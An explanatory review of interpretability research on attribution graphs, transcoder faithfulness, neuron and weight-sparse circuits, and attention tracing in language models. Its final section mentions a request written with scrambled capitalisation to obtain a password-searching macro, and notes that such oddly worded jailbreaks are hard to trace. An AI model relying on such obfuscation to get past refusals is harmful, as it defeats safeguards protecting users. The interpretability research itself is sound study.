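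Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, measured how much such choices matter when injecting a rhyme word into small open models. The best injection strength varied from 1 to 25 between setups. In one Qwen3-0.6B setup, replacing a single injected feature with another raised the effect from 3.5 times the original probability to 33,860 times, but the original probability was so small that the word still reached only 0.9%. Jacopin recommends reporting the probabilities as well as their ratio.

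Some precautions reduce this freedom. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any edit. Mazur and colleagues built about 150 graphs for their image-model study and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked. For ten experiments, people compared the images before and after an edit without knowing which was which, choosing from labels fixed in advance. But these precautions don't show how often graphs succeed in general. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from the successes.

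### A circuit that researchers already knew

Another way to test a graph is to build one for a behavior that researchers have already explained by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used the "greater than" task in GPT-2 Small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Earlier research had found MLP neurons that suppress numbers below the starting year and promote those above it.

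Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder, made an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt and selected influential features. It then changed the starting year about 100 times and calculated which end years each feature promoted. The graph led to relevant features. The feature that contributed most to the answer "18" typically activates before later dates, even when they are written in Roman numerals.

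However, that feature hardly responded to the starting year. It favored end years above 60 whatever the prompt, so it could promote 62 when the starting year was 90. Other features responded to very few starting years. One was active only for years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11, which looks more like a lookup table than a comparison. A feature that ranked 14th of 137 had the opposite of the expected effect, promoting low numbers and suppressing high ones. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, and its top-activating texts included the "and" in "pros and cons".

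Goodfire considers the exercise a partial success, and it is hard to conclude more from these data. The calculation covers each feature's direct effect on the output, not the effect of removing it. Several features that look wrong individually could still produce a correct comparison together. Goodfire acknowledges that choosing features from one prompt favors narrow ones, and averaging over many starting years might give a cleaner result. But someone who read only the graph for 1711 could easily have taken a feature for the number 11 to be a general "greater than" feature.

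### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming is a good case for stating predictions in advance because there are two conflicting accounts of how a model does it. The model may choose the rhyme word only when it reaches the end of the line, or it may choose the word earlier and write towards it.

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. Suppressing both and adding a "green" feature changed the last word only when done at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers injected a planned word into 25 other poems, the new line ended with that word 70% of the time. However, they found features for planned words in only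 about half the poems they examined.

Hanna and Ameisen defined two conditions for planning that a model can fail. In forward planning, a representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. An "Austin" feature active early in "The capital of Texas is Austin" could meet the first condition. It would meet the second only if it also helped produce "is", which is unlikely because "is" would fit any capital.

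Hanna and Ameisen first applied the conditions to the choice between "a" and "an" in Qwen3 models. Switching off features for a planned word such as "accountant" made "an" less likely where the models had been right, and multiplying them by 5 helped where the models had been wrong. Amplifying random features didn't help. When they blocked knock-on effects through other features, the edits had much less effect. The "accountant" features therefore promote "an" at least partly through other features, which supports the intermediate "say a/an" step in the graph.

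The rhyming test supported the planning claim less well. At the end of a couplet's first line, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the features for its rhyme by −3 and added the features for another couplet's rhyme at 7 times their activation. They found both factors by trial and error. The result satisfies the first condition, since the larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhyming without an edit.

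To test whether the model planned backward from the rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the lines written under steering and from the original lines, then had the steered model complete both. If it had been writing towards the new rhyme, that rhyme should have been more likely after the steered lines, but it was about equally likely after either. They conclude that these models mostly don't plan backward in couplets, although the largest showed slight signs of it. If changing the rhyme had been the only criterion, the same steering results would have looked like evidence of planning.

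Jacopin ran a stricter test of the line break on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using criteria written down before the main runs. Injecting a rhyme word worked at only one position, as in Haiku, but that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme. Random features also tended to have their largest effect there. An edit may therefore work at a single position only because its path to the output is shortest there.

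When Jacopin steered at the line break and let one Gemma model write the whole line, the injected word came first in 703 of 720 lines, and the rhyme at the end did not change to match it. Without using the transcoder, Jacopin then replaced the model's entire state at the line break with its state from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the edit, a difference small enough to be chance. Features missing from the transcoder can't explain this result, because the edit didn't use transcoder features.

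The replacement is close to the test in *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which counts a position as a causally active planning site only if swapping in the state from another rhyme substantially redirects the output. Jacopin doesn't take the failure as a refutation of the Haiku finding, since the models tested are far smaller than Haiku. But size may not fully explain the failure. In *What's the plan?* (2026), steering the rhyme at the line break works in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size.

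## When the replacement model works differently from the original

Two programs can sort the same list into the same order by different steps, and their outputs would not reveal the difference. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses this comparison to explain a risk with transcoders. An SAE only describes the model's state at one point, so an odd choice of features makes the description harder to read but not false. A transcoder also implies an account of how one state leads to the next, and that account can be false even if every state it predicts is right.

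A replacement model can resemble the original in three separate ways: it can give the same outputs, reconstruct each MLP's output with low error, or be mechanistically faithful, meaning that it reaches its results by the same steps. An attribution graph is a claim about the original's steps, so it depends on mechanistic faithfulness. Ameisen and colleagues tested this only indirectly, by perturbing both models and comparing the changes.

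In practice, a replacement model can do well on one of these properties and poorly on another. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B and trained a simple linear correction for the result. This matched the original model's outputs more closely than transcoders did, although its reconstruction error was much higher. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested a transcoder on a model whose true writing directions are known. The transcoder's normalized error was only 0.01, but its writing directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, an angle of about 45 degrees. The similarity was lower for SAE features, at 0.465.

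### A transcoder that memorizes

Olah's example is a small network with a fully known mechanism. It computes the absolute value of each input with two neurons:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data finds these neurons almost exactly. Olah then repeated one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, so that in one experiment it made up 5% of the training data. The network has no special treatment for $p$, but the transcoder acquired a feature that does:

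$$p\ \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

This "datapoint feature" becomes active on $p$ and writes $p$ as the output. The transcoder has memorized something that the network never memorized.

The sparsity penalty favors the datapoint feature, which gives the right output on $p$ by itself. The network's own method also gives the right output, but it needs three active features, one for each nonzero input. Olah varied how often $p$ appeared and how heavily training penalized active features, and found that the product of the two controlled how much the transcoder memorized.

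For example, let $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, so that the datapoint feature has an activation of 1 on $p$. The ordinary features must now stay off on $p$, or the output would be too large. In Olah's experiment, they did this by rotating. Suppose the feature for $x_1$ now reads $x_1 - 0.6x_2 - 0.6x_3$, and the features for $x_2$ and $x_3$ change in the same way.

| First three inputs | Network's output | Transcoder's output |
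|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0) |

If inputs like those in the last two rows are rare in the training data, the average error stays low. But a user who halves the activity on $p$ would get a completely wrong prediction from the transcoder.

### Matching Jacobians

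Olah's proposed repair uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three inputs and outputs near $p$, the tables for the network and for the transcoder above are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

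In the network, each output depends only on its own input, but in the transcoder, raising $x_2$ also raises $y_1$ because the datapoint feature connects them. The tables differ by 1 in six entries, so the sum of squared differences is 6, even though the outputs on $p$ are identical.

Olah adds this sum to the training loss. Computing full Jacobians for a large MLP would cost too much, but there is a cheap estimate. One multiplies both by the same random vector $v$ and compares the results, which gives the right penalty on average, up to a constant:

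$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2 \ \propto\ \mathbb{E}_v\, \lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v \rVert^2$$

In the toy case, the new penalty removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the first three inputs remained slightly rotated. Olah sees two difficulties for real models. A transcoder could match the Jacobian artificially by using barely active features with large weights, which change the Jacobian while adding little to the sparsity penalty. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian contains small traces of those others, which a clean description should leave out. Olah presents this work as preliminary, comparable to a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

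Shabalin and Piotrowski have since compared Jacobians in real models. In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Nearly all the agreement came from what they call neuron features, which have almost the same reading and writing directions as a single neuron. These features alone matched the full transcoder's similarity, while all the others together reached about 0.05.

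They also trained transcoders for one layer of the model twice, from different random starting points. In transcoders with a million features, only about 22,000 features recurred in the second run. If the others described steps in the MLP, we would expect more of them to recur. However, a Jacobian covers only very small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test how the transcoders behave under larger interventions. Olah's point about superposition also means that a score well below 1 could be acceptable, though it seems unlikely to justify a score of 0.05.

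### Two steps rewritten as one

Olah thinks there is a limit to how much a transcoder's computation can differ from the original model's, because the transcoder has to predict the model's real state after each nonlinear step. Two sorting programs that had to match each other's memory after every step would probably be the same program. The limit is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, which must also match every MLP's output but can compute a late layer's output from features they read many layers earlier.

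*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem on a network that the researchers wired by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), with inputs of 1 for true and −1 for false. The first MLP has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 and the other is 0. If they are equal, both are 0. The pair $g$ and $h$ does the same for $c$ and $d$. The second MLP has a single neuron that combines the results:

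$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

It equals 1 only if both XORs are true.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both MLPs perfectly, yet with enough pressure towards sparsity, none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features did everything, like a lookup table. Four of them each recognized one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and the other four recognized cases in which one XOR is false. In simplified form, the transcoder computes the answer as

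$$\begin{aligned} i = {} & \text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3) \\ & + \text{ReLU}(b-a+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(b-a-c+d-3) \end{aligned}$$

This is correct for every input of 1s and −1s, but it takes one step where the network takes two. A graph drawn from it would show no path from the XORs to the answer, implying that blocking the first MLP's output to the second would have no effect. In the real network, blocking that output destroys the answer. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same data was also correct for every input, and its second-layer features took input only from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the network does.

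Training favors the shortcut because extra decoders add almost nothing to the penalty. A transcoder that limits only the number of active features doesn't penalize extra decoders at all. With the tanh penalty described earlier, the penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's writing directions. Adding a second direction of equal length makes that vector only $\sqrt{2}$ times as long. If the expression inside the tanh was 3, it rises to 4.24, and the penalty goes from 0.995 to 0.9996. A separate feature in the second layer would add another 0.995.

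Anthropic had a good reason to allow the extra decoders. Successive layers of a real model often strengthen the same feature, as in the seven-step "Copenhagen" path described earlier. Ameisen and colleagues treat such layers as parts of one large MLP. Replacing the path with one feature omits a step only if a later layer needs the earlier result to compute something new, rather than just adding more of the same direction. A researcher can test for this by cutting the link between the layers in the original model. The model's behavior should stay largely the same if the layers only reinforce each other, but not if the later layer depends on the earlier one.

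### One license, two explanations

The same researchers looked for signs of such shortcuts in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. For GPT-2, they trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active at a time. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. For Gemma, they traced several dozen prompts using publicly available transcoders. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the direct contribution to the top answer came from the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders all layers contributed comparably.

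Shortcuts would produce this pattern, but so would harmlessly merging repeated features, which also moves activity into the layer where a feature first appears. The researchers' most specific evidence comes from one prompt, the text of the MIT software license. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma predicts "sell" with near certainty.

The per-layer graph shows two groups of features behind this prediction. One promotes forms of the word, such as "sell", "sold" and "sale". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. On this account, the model uses its general knowledge of grammar, and a few memorized details of the license lead it to choose "sell". The cross-layer graph also has features that promote "sell", but they draw mainly on features in the first two layers that identify particular tokens or are always active. On this account, the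 model recalls the text from memory.

The researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list group in the cross-layer graph, so they tested whether the group was real. Its features were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and none of 20 control prompts. Steering them with a factor of −0.7 changed "sell" to "selling". The same steering had a similar effect on a made-up license, which the model cannot have memorized.

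This is fairly good evidence that the cross-layer graph leaves out something that affects the answer. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the per-layer account, because the model could recall "sell" from memory and still be affected by a disturbance to its representation of tense. The researchers accept that the cross-layer transcoder could be right in this case and that the intermediate steps could be artifacts of the per-layer ones.

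One commenter on an early version of the work objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested trying the Boolean network on numbers other than 1 and −1. The simplified formula does fail there. For $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$, $c = 0.5$ and $d = 0$, the network gives 1 and the formula gives 0.5. One of the researchers replied that even perfect agreement would not show that the formula works the way the network does, since two different methods of multiplication can agree on every pair of numbers. That is true, but a user who wants to predict what an edit will do has little reason to care about a difference that no input or edit could reveal.

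Another commenter had already tried the fix the researchers considered most promising, penalizing each decoder separately. In transcoders for Qwen3 models, this barely changed how active features were spread across layers. That may count against the researchers' explanation, or the fix may be too weak. If the separate decoder lengths stay inside the tanh, a second decoder would raise the expression there from 3 to 6 but the penalty by only 0.005. A simpler option would be to let features write only to the next few layers, for example five. Shortcuts could still skip steps within that range, but they could no longer skip most of the model.

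Shabalin and Piotrowski add a preliminary result from two public cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature used its cross-layer decoders, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They suspect that the cross-layer connections don't reflect the model's own computation. However, a feature that the model does build across several layers would not resemble a single neuron either.

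### Tracing the model's own neurons

Researchers can avoid these problems by tracing circuits through neurons, which are part of the model itself. Earlier attempts produced circuits too large to be useful. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to two choices. Researchers had used the MLP's output vector instead of its neurons' activations, and switching to the activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. They had also estimated each neuron's importance with a noisy method that averages many gradients. Arora and colleagues instead use a single backward pass that freezes attention weights and treats other nonlinear steps as linear.

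In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form in subject–verb agreement. Fixing all other neurons at their averages left that preference almost intact, and fixing only those 200 removed almost all of it. Circuits of the same size built from SAE features did no better.

On the Dallas question, the method found 257 important neurons in the instruction-tuned version of the model. Arora and colleagues picked 23 with meaningful machine-written descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other state capitals. Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Across 50 such questions, turning down a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most cases.

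This removes the transcoder and its error nodes, and all the tests use the original model. But the list of important neurons still comes from a linear approximation that holds attention fixed, much like an attribution graph. People also choose what to show. The diagram of the Dallas circuit leaves out more than 90% of the neurons the method found, and Arora and colleagues had already excluded 12 neurons by hand. When a circuit for subject–verb agreement also specified the connections between neurons, it needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

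Researchers still dispute how readable neurons are. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its neurons for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers ablated a neuron and substituted activations predicted from its description, they recovered 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. The 73% is more impressive than the 95%, because random text is an easy contrast and the substitution tests whether the description captures what the model uses. However, the substitution test covers only strong activations.

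In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for confusing neurons. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative sides separately and estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of these sides have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These rough figures come from preliminary audits and, as Cammarata notes, depend on what counts as one job.

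Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker ones are more mixed. Neurons also miss some specific patterns. Across 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature's top example contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron's almost never did. Gemma 3 4B used three neurons for the color red, each of which also responds to other things. Transcoder features combined them into something closer to "red".

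The overlap between the two approaches is partly reassuring for users of transcoder graphs, because neuron features correspond to something in the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the contributions of neuron features involved in addition cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the graph nodes for all but one of the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested. In early layers they never made up more than a third, so graphs there depend more on features that may be products of training the transcoder.

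### Splitting up the weights

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides the model's weights instead of its activations. The method splits each weight matrix into simple pieces and a small remainder, which add up exactly to the original matrix. A separate network estimates which pieces the model needs at each token.

The test of faithfulness is stricter than usual. The output must stay the same when one removes any combination of the unneeded pieces, wholly or in part, not just all of them at once. Suppose two pieces add +5 and −5 to a logit. Removing both changes nothing, so they pass as unneeded under the usual test. The stricter test counts both as needed, because removing either alone shifts the logit by 5. Since nobody can try every combination, training uses random ones and ones that an algorithm chooses to do as much damage as possible.

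Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition had about 10,000 usable pieces, of which about 205 were needed at each token. The model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84 under random partial removal, and to between 2.94 and 3.02 when it kept only the needed pieces or only those above a cutoff. The algorithm could still break the result if it searched long enough for a damaging combination. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to such searches would be desirable, but they describe the decomposition as "clearly not at all robust" to the longer one.

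With each method's standard training, the pieces preserved more of the model's performance than equally sparse transcoders of either kind. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained all methods on the same objective, although the pieces did better when the test differed from the training objective.

### Models with few connections

OpenAI went further and trained new models to be easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most weights to zero during training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

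The models were trained on Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could perform it with every other part fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another records its type, and an attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Removing a circuit's few parts from the intact model severely hurt performance.

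The best evidence is a successful prediction based on the circuit for closing nested lists. In this circuit, the model estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If so, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The complete sparse model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A circuit that only fit the original examples would probably not have led to this prediction.

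However, the search for small circuits is a weak point. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced the main result on a model trained on simple stories, then ran the search on a nonsensical task in which the correct word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time. It had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". Some nodes also behaved differently once the rest of the model was removed. One was active on male names in the full model but on female names in the circuit.

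In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun that matches the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only pairs of opposite gender, so choosing the opposite of the second name's gender also gave the right answer. Many of the 77 successful searches found a circuit that failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun a probability of 0.81 on those prompts, so it cannot have been relying on the second name in this way. Drori attributes the mismatch to the search, not to sparse training. Setting removed parts to zero may have contributed. Drori chose this method because it gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages.

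In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) test individual weights without choosing a task. They remove one weight at a time, have a language model write a short rule for where the weight matters, and test the rule on new text. The rule held up for 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in a sparse story model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short description that passes this test.

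Users can browse the MLPs of OpenAI's model on Neuronpedia, where Lin and colleagues warn that the work "has not yet been fully validated". Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as equally capable ordinary models, so Gao and colleagues don't expect the approach to produce frontier models.

They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit to make it write a colon had a weaker effect. Used this way, the sparse model is again a substitute for the model being explained, and like a transcoder, it could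 reach the same activations by different steps.

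## What attribution graphs leave out: attention, errors and inactive features

An attribution graph would have gaps even if every transcoder feature matched a real step in the original model. It treats the attention patterns as fixed, cannot explain whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, and includes only features that were active on the prompt. On some prompts, the step that decides the answer falls into one of these gaps, and the rest of the graph can still look sensible.

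### Where a head looks and what it copies

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, split each attention head into two parts. The query-key (QK) circuit decides where the head looks. For the current token $q$ and each earlier token $k$, it computes a score from the two residual streams and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Leaving out a scaling factor,

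$$s_{qk} = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad w_{qk} = \frac{e^{s_{qk}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{qj}}}$$

The output-value (OV) circuit determines what the head copies, adding $\sum_k w_{qk}\, W_{OV}\, x_k$ to the stream at $q$. An attribution graph freezes the weights $w_{qk}$, so its edges show what the OV circuits moved but not why the QK circuits assigned high weights to those tokens.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem using the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier name to the answer, which a reader could have guessed. It doesn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because the name had followed an earlier "Aunt". Researchers had already explained this behavior in small models through induction heads, so Ameisen and colleagues concede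 that their method is a step backward here.

The gap can mislead readers. For example, asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answers B. The graph traces this answer to features on and just after the letter B in the list of options. It doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right, so a reader might conclude that the model merely copied a letter. Ameisen and colleagues later found three "correct answer" features that are active on the right option, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role.

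Some invented numbers show why the graph misses such a feature. Suppose a head at the end of the prompt gives the three options scores of 1, 3 and 1, and a "correct answer" feature on option B supplies 2 of B's 3 points. The attention weights are then 11%, 79% and 11%. If each option adds 6 times its weight to the logit of its own letter, B leads by 4.1. Without the feature, each option would get a third of the attention and B would have no lead. But the local replacement model keeps the attention weights fixed at their original values, so removing the feature has no effect through attention. The feature that decided the answer could therefore rank near the bottom of the graph, and pruning might remove it.

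### Tracing the attention scores

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to cover this step. If SAE features describe the residual stream at both tokens, the score splits into a sum over pairs of features:

$$s_{qk} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a_j\; d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j + \text{terms for constants and errors}$$

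Here $a_i$ and $d_i$ are the activation and writing direction of a feature at the attending token, and $a_j$ and $d_j$ are those of a feature at the token it attends to. The formula multiplies the activations, so a pair contributes only when both features are active. A hundred active features at each token give 10,000 pairs, which the software sorts by the size of their contribution.

The researcher also has to know which heads to examine. An edge between distant layers can pass through several heads in sequence, and the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a model with 32 heads per layer, a signal can cross a layer through any of the 32 or stay in the residual stream, so three layers allow 33³, or about 36,000, routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing SAE features at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. They can then calculate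 how much of the edge each head in that layer carried.

However, they give up transcoders, so contributions through the MLPs are no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for the prompt being studied. Kamath and colleagues tried two other designs, but reconstruction errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the method found two groups of heads. One group copies the information that the previous word was "Aunt" onto the first "Sally", mainly because features for first names respond to features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." The other group attends from the end of the prompt to names, especially names of aunts and uncles, and carries "Sally" forward to that position.

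To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where they entered the QK circuits of selected heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. The edit had to cover 3% to 10% of the model's heads, apparently because of self-repair. When the researchers froze the attention of all other heads, editing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

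For the question about the war, the heads that carry "B" to the answer tend to attend to "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to A or C changed the model's answer. This explains the answer much better than the original graph did, but it leaves most of the question open, namely how the model determines which option is correct.

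A third example shows that two ordinary graphs can have similar edges and opposite answers. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features behind the answer get strong input from features on "banana", and differences in this input don't explain the different answers. Kamath and colleagues found that different heads carried the edges in the two cases. One set attends to "banana" when the color fits, and another when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the QK inputs of these heads flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The reverse flip took stronger steering.

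These are case studies, and Kamath and colleagues don't report how often such explanations hold up overall. Luger and colleagues later examined the multiple-choice head on ordinary text and found no multiple-choice questions among its top-activating examples. The head seems to have a broader role, finding content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, for instance in dialogues and sentiment classification. Their best guess is that these examples all show a single behavior, but they are not fully convinced.

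A score also explains only part of an attention weight, because the weight depends on other tokens' scores too. Luger and colleagues describe a head that reacts to lists such as five cities, four of them in a named country and one abroad. In 98% of 185 such sentences, the head's attention from the country's name gave more weight to the foreign city than to any of the other four. The head's vectors for a country and its own cities point partly in opposite directions (an average cosine of −0.47), which lowers those cities' scores, while its vectors for a country and foreign cities are almost unrelated (0.01). The foreign city seems to get the most weight because the other cities' scores are low, so a user who examined only the foreign city's score would find little to explain its weight. Kamath and colleagues' method can calculate the other tokens' scores as well, but a person has to look through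 them by hand.

### Replacing attention with sparse parts

Another approach is to do for attention what transcoders do for MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, which replaces an attention layer with many small attention units. Only a few units are active at a time, and each writes along a single direction. The paper's 2025 version combines these units with transcoders in a two-layer model. The resulting graph shows a clear induction circuit, but the model was too small for more interesting behavior.

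The OpenMOSS graphs for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia use Lorsa for attention and transcoders for the MLPs, which OpenMOSS together calls a complete replacement model. Triangles mark the attention units. When a user selects one, a side panel supplies the missing explanation by listing the features, and pairs of features, that contributed most to its attention score. However, Lin and colleagues give no figure in their announcement for how closely the units reproduce Qwen's attention, so users should at least check how much of each graph's influence comes from error nodes.

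Luger and colleagues point out a drawback of letting each unit write in only one direction. A head that copies whatever name it attends to can write many different outputs, so Lorsa has to split it into many units, although copying may be better understood as one behavior. The units' QK circuits also remain complicated. And because Lorsa learns new QK circuits, its units could attend to the right token through a different computation from the one the original heads use. Transcoders carry the same risk of unfaithfulness.

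In November 2026, nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, described a replacement for all of GPT-2 that uses separate transcoders for the QK circuits, the values that heads copy and the MLPs. The QK part consists of one set of features for the token that is looking and another for the tokens it may look at. From these it rebuilds the query vector $\hat{q}$ and key vector $\hat{k}$ of every head, and computes the score as

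$$\hat{S}_{ts} = \frac{\hat{q}_t \cdot \hat{k}_s}{8}$$

These scores are judged by how well they reproduce each head's attention pattern. About 10 to 20 features are active per token on each side, and later layers need more. A single score therefore involves about 100 to 400 feature pairs, far fewer than the 10,000 in the example above.

Researchers can also change the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this by training an existing model further until most attention connections have no effect. Accounting for 90% of the attribution behind an average graph edge took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in ordinary GPT-2. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads covered 80% of the attribution in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in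 the ordinary one. Computing a graph took minutes instead of hours. These figures measure the size of the explanation, not its accuracy. The graph also describes the retrained model, and spreading the same work over forty heads may serve a purpose in the original.

### Where a trace runs into an error node

A user who follows a path back to an error node learns that something at that layer and token affected the answer, but cannot trace the path any further.

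In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refused a request for a macro that searches for passwords, written with scrambled spelling and capitals such as "SEaRChEs" and "pASWORdS". Features related to refusal were active at the start of the reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the refusal could not be traced to its source. Someone who looked only at the features might think that the refusal began with the reply itself, as general caution, even though the model must have recognized something in the request.

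Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the transcoder was trained on typical text and the prompt is far from typical. The same should apply to other unusual input, which is a problem for studying jailbreaks that rely on odd wording, as many do.

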